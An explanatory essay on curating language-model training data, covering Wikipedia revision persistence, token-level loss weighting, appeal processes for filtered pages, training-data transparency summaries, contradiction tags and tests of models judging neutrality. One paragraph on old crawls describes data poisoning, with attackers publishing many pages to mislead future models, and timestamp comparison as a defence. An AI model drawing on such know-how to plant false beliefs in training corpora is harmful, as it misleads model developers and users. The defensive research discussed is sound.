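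None of these procedures seems to have been used to build a published pretraining corpus. Researchers have shown that the computation is feasible, but not that models trained on stable revisions learn fewer false facts. An easy first step would be to count how many articles in an existing corpus's copy of Wikipedia contain an edit that someone has since reverted. This requires no training, and if the proportion is close to one in 10,000, training models on stable revisions to test the effect may not be worthwhile.

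### Weighting single words

Going back to an older version also discards any good changes made since. Because the training loss is a sum over tokens, a curator could instead give each token its own weight:

loss for a document = sum over its tokens of w(token) × −log p(token | preceding text)

A token with a weight of 0 still serves as context for later tokens, but the model isn't trained to predict it. Adler and de Alfaro's software already labels every word with the version in which it first appeared. In the vandalised sentence, only "1899" would be new, so a low weight on that word would affect only the error. But after a revert, the correct year would also be labelled as new, because the software recognises restored text only in runs of at least four words. A curator could prevent this by first removing the reverts and the edits they undid, as in *WPTokens*.

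Weighting individual tokens has worked in pretraining, at least for a different purpose. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep medical knowledge out of a model without harming its knowledge of biology, as a stand-in for removing dangerous knowledge. They used a classifier to mark the medical tokens in FineWeb-Edu and excluded those tokens from the loss. In one version, they also replaced the tokens with a placeholder in the model's input. For the same reduction in medical knowledge, filtering tokens harmed the model's knowledge of biology less than dropping whole documents did.

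The effect grew with scale. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained normally needed only 1/7,000 of the computation to predict medical text as well as the model with hidden tokens. When Rathi and Radford dropped whole documents instead, the normally trained model needed about 1/30 of the computation to match the filtered one.

This result supports weighting text word by word, but medical terms are much easier to recognise than false claims. The labels would have to come from persistence, and many of them would be wrong. Rathi and Radford found that even a poor classifier could work if they lowered its threshold, so that it removed more text, and trained for long enough. A reliability filter used this way would remove many true statements along with the false ones.

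Other researchers weight tokens by how useful they are for training. In a method by Lin and colleagues (2024), which *ssToken* (2025) describes, a reference model helps to select tokens:

excess loss = loss of the model in training − loss of the reference model

Training then concentrates on tokens with a high excess loss, since the model can probably still learn to predict those. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model in training has a loss of 5 for both years, and the reference model has a loss of 1 for 1889 and 7 for 1899. The excess losses are 4 and −2, so the method would favour the correct year. If the date were instead that of an obscure village church's opening, the reference model would have learned neither year, and the right and wrong dates would score about the same. Revision history could be more useful there, if someone had checked the article.

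Most of these methods use a model to recalculate the weights. *Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) instead sets them in advance from word statistics, and a curator could store persistence weights in the same way. No one appears to have trained a model with persistence weights. A careful first test would use mild ones, perhaps 0.5 for words that no other editor has yet had a chance to revise, because some of those words are genuine corrections.

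### Has anyone checked the text?

Adler and de Alfaro write that if a contribution has survived for a long time, "its quality is essentially proven", because every later editor has implicitly voted for it. This is reasonable for a busy article but not for one that hardly anyone reads. Suppose that a share f of new claims is false, and that each careful reader removes a false claim with probability q and never removes a true one. After n careful readers:

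share of surviving claims that are false = f(1 − q)ⁿ / [f(1 − q)ⁿ + 1 − f]

If 5% of passages are false when they are added, and each careful reader has a 10% chance of catching and removing a false one, the false share of the surviving passages falls to 1.8% after ten careful readers and 0.03% after fifty. With no readers, it stays at 5%, even after ten years. A hoax that few people read can therefore last for years and look trustworthy because of its age.

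Adler and de Alfaro counted later versions instead of days, which avoids rewarding text merely for its age. But a bot that repairs a link also creates a new version, and so does a volunteer who adds a category without reading the article. A curator could ignore such edits and consider how many people watch the page. Wikimedia Enterprise supplies this number, which was 527 for the article on the 2024 Summer Olympics.

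Persistence scores would also have failed on the captured Croatian edition, where the administrators' reputations would have risen and those of the critics they blocked would have fallen.

Even in a healthy community, text that deserves to survive can shift the balance of a corpus. *Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) examines 125 edits by the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, volunteers who add sourced material on animal welfare to articles about companies, politicians and other subjects. The edits follow Wikipedia's policies, so there would be no reason for a persistence filter to remove them. A small model's perplexity on animal welfare text was 8.4 after further training on the volunteers' passages, compared with 12.4 after further training on other Wikipedia text.

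The experiment shows less than the paper's subtitle, *How Wikipedia advocacy shapes LLM values*, suggests. Brazilek and colleagues trained the model on 118 short passages rather than a full corpus, and measured how well it predicted text rather than what it said in conversation. They also didn't compare the passages with animal welfare text by other writers, so the effect may come from the topic and not from the volunteers' emphasis. Still, a few people can add a lot to the little text a corpus has on a narrow subject, and persistence can't show whether the result is balanced.

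### Websites without a public history

Most websites don't publish old versions of their pages or let outsiders edit them. Carlini and colleagues point out that Common Crawl has no trusted version of a page to go back to and no moderator who catches bad changes. Code repositories and some question-and-answer sites do keep public histories, but they make up a small part of the web.

A curator could use repeated crawls as a rough substitute for revision history, comparing copies of the same page before discarding all but the newest. If the hobbyist's page on the Eiffel Tower gave the opening year as 1899 until 2021 and as 1889 from 2022, the change would be good evidence that 1899 was a mistake. The curator could then look for the same mistake on pages that had copied the hobbyist's.

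An unchanged page is much weaker evidence. A sentence survives on Wikipedia when people who could have removed it leave it alone, but only the hobbyist can change the hobbyist's page. If the page still says 1899 after ten years, the hobbyist may have forgotten about it.

Old copies are more useful against deliberate manipulation. In *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, Wang and Feizi propose using timestamps because existing defences often fail when an attacker adds more false text than expected. Someone who wants to mislead next year's models can publish thousands of pages today but can't insert them into a crawl from 2015. If a claim about a long-settled subject appears on many sites now but on none in the older crawls, a curator has a reason to check it. This comparison doesn't work for recent events, which the older crawls predate.

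## What would a dispute process for training data look like?

When an old crawl or a contradictory page gives a curator reason to doubt a claim, someone still has to decide what to do. Wikipedia's editors make such decisions in public, give reasons and can change their minds. Developers of language models publish much less, and none of those discussed here appear to let outsiders challenge how they treat a particular page on grounds of accuracy. People can't read a whole corpus, but they could settle disputed cases and check random samples.

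### How a dispute over one page could work

Suppose a reader reports that the hobbyist's page on the Eiffel Tower gives the wrong opening year. The curator needs published criteria that cover the complaint. "Drop every page that scores below 3" is clear but doesn't address false dates. A more useful rule might mark a claim if two independent reliable sources contradict it, and drop a page only if most of the claims checked are false. Publishing such a rule also helps people evade it. Wikipedia's editors accept that risk because they can step in when someone follows a rule's wording but defeats its purpose. A filter can't do this, so the curator would need people to review suspicious cases.

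Wikipedia's closing editors write down their reasons, and a curator could do the same in a decision log. An entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Document | The hobbyist's page, as crawled in March 2023 |
| Passage | The sentence that gives the opening year as 1899 |
| Rule | Two independent reliable sources contradict the claim |
| Evidence | A history of the tower and a newspaper report from 1889 |
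| Decision | Keep the page and mark the sentence |
| Decided by | A reviewer, after a reader's report |
| Appeal possible until | The team fixes the contents of the next corpus |

The entry has to identify the exact copy, because the hobbyist may correct the page later.

People can appeal only if they can find out what happened to a page. The hobbyist might object to losing a whole site over one date, and a reader might object that the page is still in the corpus. Spammers would also appeal in large numbers. To limit this, the process could follow Wikipedia's burden of proof and require anyone who appeals to name a specific claim and supply a source for it.

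Someone outside the curation team should decide appeals, since the Croatian Wikipedia showed what can happen when the people who make decisions also control objections to them. Outsiders should also check a random sample of uncontested decisions. Appeals alone would be a biased sample, because owners of small websites who don't know their sites are in a corpus will never file one.

Finally, a decision is reversible only if the curator keeps what the filter removed. The team could store dropped pages with their log entries and restore them in the next corpus, except where the law requires deletion. Restoring a page doesn't change a finished model, so appeals need to come before training starts, or the hobbyist will have to wait for the next model.

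### What developers publish now

Dolma 3 meets part of this standard. The Olmo team has published its topic and quality classifiers, so an outsider can run them on a page. But the quality tiers described in *Olmo 3* are relative, so an unchanged page can drop a tier when better-scoring pages on the same topic join the pool. The hobbyist could learn the page's score and tier, but neither would be a reason that the hobbyist could dispute with evidence about the tower.

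Closed laboratories disclose less. In late 2025, OpenAI and Google described the training data of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 only very briefly, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*. European law now requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template that the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) introduced as a common minimum. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026.

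Researchers at Trinity College Dublin grade these summaries from A+ to F. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 80 summaries and 46 models for which the researchers could not find one. The summary for Apertus, an open Swiss model, has an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. Anthropic's summary for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 has a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra has a C+ and a D+.

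The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) explains some of the low marks. It credits Anthropic with separate summaries for models in the same family, which often reveal important differences. But it criticises vague wording, such as a statement that "some data" dates from before a certain day. It also found that no provider, including Anthropic, had listed the websites it crawled, although the template has a field for them. Most providers named Common Crawl without saying which snapshots they had used.

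The hobbyist could therefore look up how Dolma 3's classifiers treat the page, but could not tell from Anthropic's summary whether the company had collected it. The grades assess the summaries rather than the data, so a C doesn't mean Anthropic's filters are bad at removing errors. Even a company with an A+ might offer no way to contest errors. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), the paper behind the grades, says the law is meant to provide transparency and help people exercise their rights, especially over copyright and personal data. A publisher can use a good summary to object that a company took its text, but the law gives no one a procedure for objecting that the text is wrong.

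### Marking a claim instead of deleting it

Deleting the hobbyist's page would also remove everything it gets right about the tower's construction. Wikipedia's editors often attach a warning to the doubtful part instead. Besides "citation needed", the inline tags include "disputed", for a statement that an editor believes may be wrong. Larger banners cover a section or a whole article. Many statements tagged "citation needed" are true.

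Researchers have turned these warnings into training data for software. Johnson and colleagues describe models by Redi and colleagues (2019) that predict whether a sentence in English, French or Italian needs a citation. In *Wiki-Reliability*, Wong, Redi and Saez-Trumper (2021) used banners instead of inline tags. They searched the English edition's full history up to September 2020 for ten common banners and discarded every version that someone had reverted. They then paired the first version that carried a banner with the first later version without it. Both versions come from the same article, so a model trained on them can't succeed by learning which subjects get more banners.

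The dataset contains about 476,000 such pairs, but 82% concern articles with no references at all. Only 6,946 concern disputed accuracy, and 1,398 concern suspected hoaxes. Wong and colleagues trained simple models to tell which version of a pair had the banner, using 20 features such as the number of links and footnotes. The best result was 62% for hoaxes, compared with 50% for guessing. The models did not read the text, so a language model might do better. The labels are also imperfect, because an editor may remove a banner without fixing the problem.

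#### Contradictions that editors have tagged

In *WikiContradict*, Hou, Pascale and colleagues (2024) examined 261 Wikipedia tags that mark an article as contradicting itself or another article, and judged only 130 to be valid. From those they wrote 253 test questions, each with two passages that lead to different answers. Each tag took them about half an hour. Some contradictions require arithmetic to detect. For instance, one passage gives the number of survivors of the *Lusitania*, while the other gives the number on board (1,959) and the number of dead (1,195).

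An answer counted as correct only if it included both versions and favoured neither. In a test on 48 of the questions, Llama 3 70B, the best of five models, did this 10.4% of the time, or 43.8% when told to consider contradictions. The same instruction raised GPT-4's score from 6.3% to 10.4%. When asked directly whether the passages conflicted, GPT-4 found the contradiction in about 88% of cases, but it also reported a conflict in 56% of cases after the researchers had edited the passages to agree.

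A tagging program with those error rates would be useless. Among 1,000 pairs of passages, 50 of which conflict, it would find 44 of the conflicting pairs and wrongly flag 532 others.

Newer models do much better at detection. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3.5 Flash on 2,293 claims, each paired with several documents, asking whether some documents supported the claim while others contradicted it. The model found 90% of the conflicts and wrongly reported one for 2.3% of the other claims. At these rates, the same 1,000 pairs would yield 45 real conflicts and 22 false alarms. The tests differ, though, and about half of the conflicts in the newer one came from datasets with deliberately falsified passages. On controversial questions with real web pages, the false alarm rate was 16%, which would mean about 156 false alarms instead of 22. In 28 of a sample of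 50 apparent errors, the human label was faulty or outdated.

A model can detect a conflict without acknowledging it in its answer. Liu and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3-32B answer 100 questions from contradictory web pages. About half of the claims in the answers still had evidence on both sides, and asking the models for balanced answers hardly helped.

Tags also go out of date. Semnani and colleagues found that editors had since resolved many of the contradictions in *WikiContradict*. Because of this and the 131 invalid tags, a curator who keeps Wikipedia's warnings should take them from the same snapshot as the text and treat them as hints.

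### One sentence, with and without its tag

One of Hou and colleagues' examples shows what a corpus loses when curators strip out these warnings. It comes from the article on Chartreuse, a French liqueur. One passage says that three monks know the secret recipe, and another says two. An editor had added the tag "inconsistent" with a comment. In simplified form:

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| What the editor saved | Only two monks know the secret recipe.{{Inconsistent: contradictory number of monks}} |
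| What a reader sees | Only two monks know the secret recipe. (inconsistent) |
| What a model gets after ordinary preprocessing | Only two monks know the secret recipe. |

Simply leaving the tag in place may not help much. The loss on the word "two" depends only on the preceding text, so it is the same with or without a tag afterwards:

loss on "two" = −log p("two" | "Only")

At that point, training therefore pushes the model towards "two" equally strongly in both cases. A tag after the sentence can affect what the model learns only indirectly, for example by teaching it which kinds of claim get tagged. A warning before the sentence becomes part of the context and could make the model treat "two" as one disputed version.

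A test could use invented monasteries. For 4,000 of them, the researchers would write two articles that give different founding years, and pick one of the two years at random to carry a warning. They would add another 4,000 monasteries for which several documents agree on one year and the warning accompanies a different one, so that the model can learn what a warning means. Then they would train the same model on five versions of the corpus:

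| Version | Treatment of the disputed sentence | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No warning | Ordinary preprocessing |
| 2 | Warning after the sentence | Wikipedia's own format |
| 3 | Warning before the sentence | Whether position matters |
| 4 | As in 3, but in the second group the warning accompanies right and wrong years equally often | Whether the model learns from the warning's record or only from its wording |
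| 5 | Sentence deleted | Whether marking works as well as deletion |

Afterwards, the researchers would ask when each monastery in the first group was founded, without any warning in the question. If the warnings had no effect, the model would choose the unmarked year in half of the answers that gave either year, with a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points. The researchers should also include monasteries whose only recorded year carries a warning, since version 5 would lose those years. Marking would be the better policy if version 3 came close to version 5 on the conflicting years and its model could still give the years that appear only with a warning, preferably with a note of doubt.

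### How much could people review?

The number of items that people can review in a year is:

reviewers × working hours per year × 60 / minutes per item

The table assumes 1,600 working hours a year and compares the result with the 9.7 billion web documents left in Dolma 3 after deduplication. Hou and colleagues needed thirty minutes for one tag. The shorter times are assumptions about quicker checks.

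| Minutes per document | Documents per reviewer | With 1,000 reviewers | Share of the corpus | Reviewers needed for all of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3,200 | 3.2 million | 0.03% | 3 million |
| 5 | 19,200 | 19.2 million | 0.2% | 505,000 |
| 1 | 96,000 | 96 million | 1% | 101,000 |

A thousand full-time reviewers could glance at one in 100 documents or properly examine one in 3,000. They would achieve more by hearing appeals and judging whole websites, because one decision about a website can cover thousands of pages.

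Random checks take much less work, because the sample needed doesn't grow with the corpus. Examining 1,000 randomly chosen decisions for half an hour each takes 500 hours, which one person could do in four months. If 10% of all decisions are wrong, the estimated error rate will usually be within two percentage points of the true rate. Outsiders would learn more from that published estimate than from most of today's summaries.

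Only software can read everything else. A model needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token it reads, so passing the 8 trillion tokens in Dolma 3's web pool through a judge with 8 billion parameters would take:

2 × 8 billion × 8 trillion ≈ 1.3 × 10²³ operations

That is about one four-thousandth of the largest current training runs, based on Mohri and colleagues' figure. Long written justifications or searches for evidence would increase the total. A large developer has the resources to run such a judge, but the judge would also have to apply the policy correctly.

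### Can language models apply an editorial policy?

*Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan et al., 2024) tested this with Wikipedia's neutrality policy. The researchers used edits in which someone had rewritten a biased passage and cited neutrality as the reason. Three models labeled 300 passages as biased or neutral, half from before such an edit and half from after. The researchers varied whether the instructions included the policy's text and whether they included ten examples.

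The best combination was right about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding the policy made no significant difference for any model. GPT-3.5 called 83% of passages biased when it had no examples, while Mistral Medium tended to call them neutral. The models often reacted to single words. For example, GPT-4 objected to the word "hypocrite" in a passage that only reported that an advertisement had called Barack Obama one.

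The study came out in 2024 but appeared at a conference in May 2026, and The Signpost reviewed it that July. In *LLMs and NPOV, 20 years of user blocks, Esperanto and Volapük Wikipedias*, Bayer and Bri report its conclusion that models are better than random individuals at spotting violations but worse than expert editors. The paper says only that they "might be". Its evidence about ordinary people comes from an older experiment in which they correctly picked out the one biased word in a sentence 37% of the time. That is a different task, so the 37% can't be compared with the 64%. The study didn't measure expert editors' accuracy either, because it treated their edits as the correct answers. Bayer and Bri also note that the models are dated, since GPT-3.5 is from 2022 and GPT-4 from 2023, though the study used a version from early 2024.

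GPT-4 was better at rewriting biased passages than the models were at finding them. It removed 79% of the words that editors had removed, but only 37% of its removals matched theirs. When 147 paid participants compared the two versions, they judged GPT-4's more neutral than the editor's about 70% of the time. In one case, an editor had changed the statement that a herbal clinic "can treat" certain conditions to "treats", while one of GPT-4's versions said it "claims to treat" them. The editors' changes, which served as the answer key, were therefore not always better, and some of the models' apparent mistakes in finding biased passages may have been defensible.

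#### Tests of newer models

In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, four models from 2026 rated the neutrality of 1,394 pairs of articles on politicians, using a written definition based on Wikipedia's policy. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated 86.9% of the articles neutral, and Claude Opus 4.6 only 25%. Their ratings must have differed on at least 61.9% of the articles, even though both models had the same text and definition. When the researchers repeated the test on 100 pairs without the definition, 86% of the ratings stayed exactly the same.

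As in the older study, the written policy apparently had little influence. The models may already know Wikipedia's policy from training, or each may apply its own idea of neutrality regardless of the instructions. The large gap between Claude and DeepSeek makes the second explanation more likely. Nobody compared the ratings with those of experienced editors, so the test can't show which model was closer to Wikipedia's practice.

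All four models, including Grok, which wrote Grokipedia, agreed that it was less neutral than Wikipedia. Models may therefore rank texts more reliably than they decide which ones pass. A curator who gives the same policy to two models could end up with very different corpora, so the curator should first set each model's cut-off using cases that people have decided.

Narrower questions might also help. Instead of asking about quality in general, *Wiki Live Challenge* (2026) uses 39 specific criteria from Wikipedia's guidelines, for instance on wording and how an article should begin. It uses Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge because that model agreed best with human evaluators. A curator could choose a judge in the same way and repeat the comparison for every new model.

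The people who check a model's verdicts also need experience. In *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025), editors told interviewers that text from language models often violates the policies on neutrality, verifiability and original research, and that newcomers find this hard to assess. If a company hires inexperienced reviewers to approve a model's verdicts, their review may add little. Semnani and colleagues tested a safer arrangement with CLAIRE, in which the software gathers the evidence and an experienced editor decides.

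### Who does the work, and who pays for it?

Every dataset of editors' tags depends on unpaid work. Assuming that placing and resolving each banner in *Wiki-Reliability* took ten minutes in total, the 476,000 pairs represent about 79,000 hours, or 50 years of full-time work. A large AI company could easily pay for that much labour, but it would find it harder to replace the editors' knowledge of their subjects and the public arguments that other people can check.

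*Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the internet* (2026) reports that the Wikimedia Foundation charges AI companies such as Google and Meta for some of their use and slows down some scrapers. Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales wants AI companies to "pay their fair share" because "hammering us with millions of requests costs real money", as quoted in Digital Journal's *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, cofounder says* (2026). These payments can cover servers and staff, but the editors remain volunteers.

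Money also can't replace the readers who become editors. *Wikipédia nourrit les IA, mais l'encyclopédie peut-elle survivre à leur appétit ?* (Claessens, 2026) describes AI systems that draw heavily on Wikipedia without always sending back readers, contributors or revenue. InternetUA's *Нема довіри. Вікіпедія не дозволить штучному інтелекту редагувати статті* (2026) reports that human traffic has fallen by 8%, which Wales called significant but not catastrophic. The figure doesn't show how many editors Wikipedia has lost, if any. But if fewer people visit, fewer will notice a wrong year and learn to correct it, and the tags and source ratings that curators want will become less complete.

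Private use could make this worse. Suppose a company copies Wikipedia's source ratings and tags, corrects them with its own staff and software, and keeps the improved version secret. Its models benefit, but Wikipedia's editors still have the old errors, and every competitor has to repeat the work. People would also have more reason to manipulate the ratings. A public relations firm that now cares about one article would have a reason to join a discussion of a newspaper's reliability if the outcome affected what several chatbots learned.

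Companies could reduce the damage by reporting the errors they find to Wikipedia. A curator whose software finds two contradictory articles could post the evidence on their talk pages. A person would have to check each report before posting it, because at CLAIRE's rate of false alarms, nearly half of the unchecked reports would waste a volunteer's time. The company should also pay its own reviewers to handle disputes about the rest of the web, since Wikipedia's volunteers never agreed to judge the hobbyist's page.
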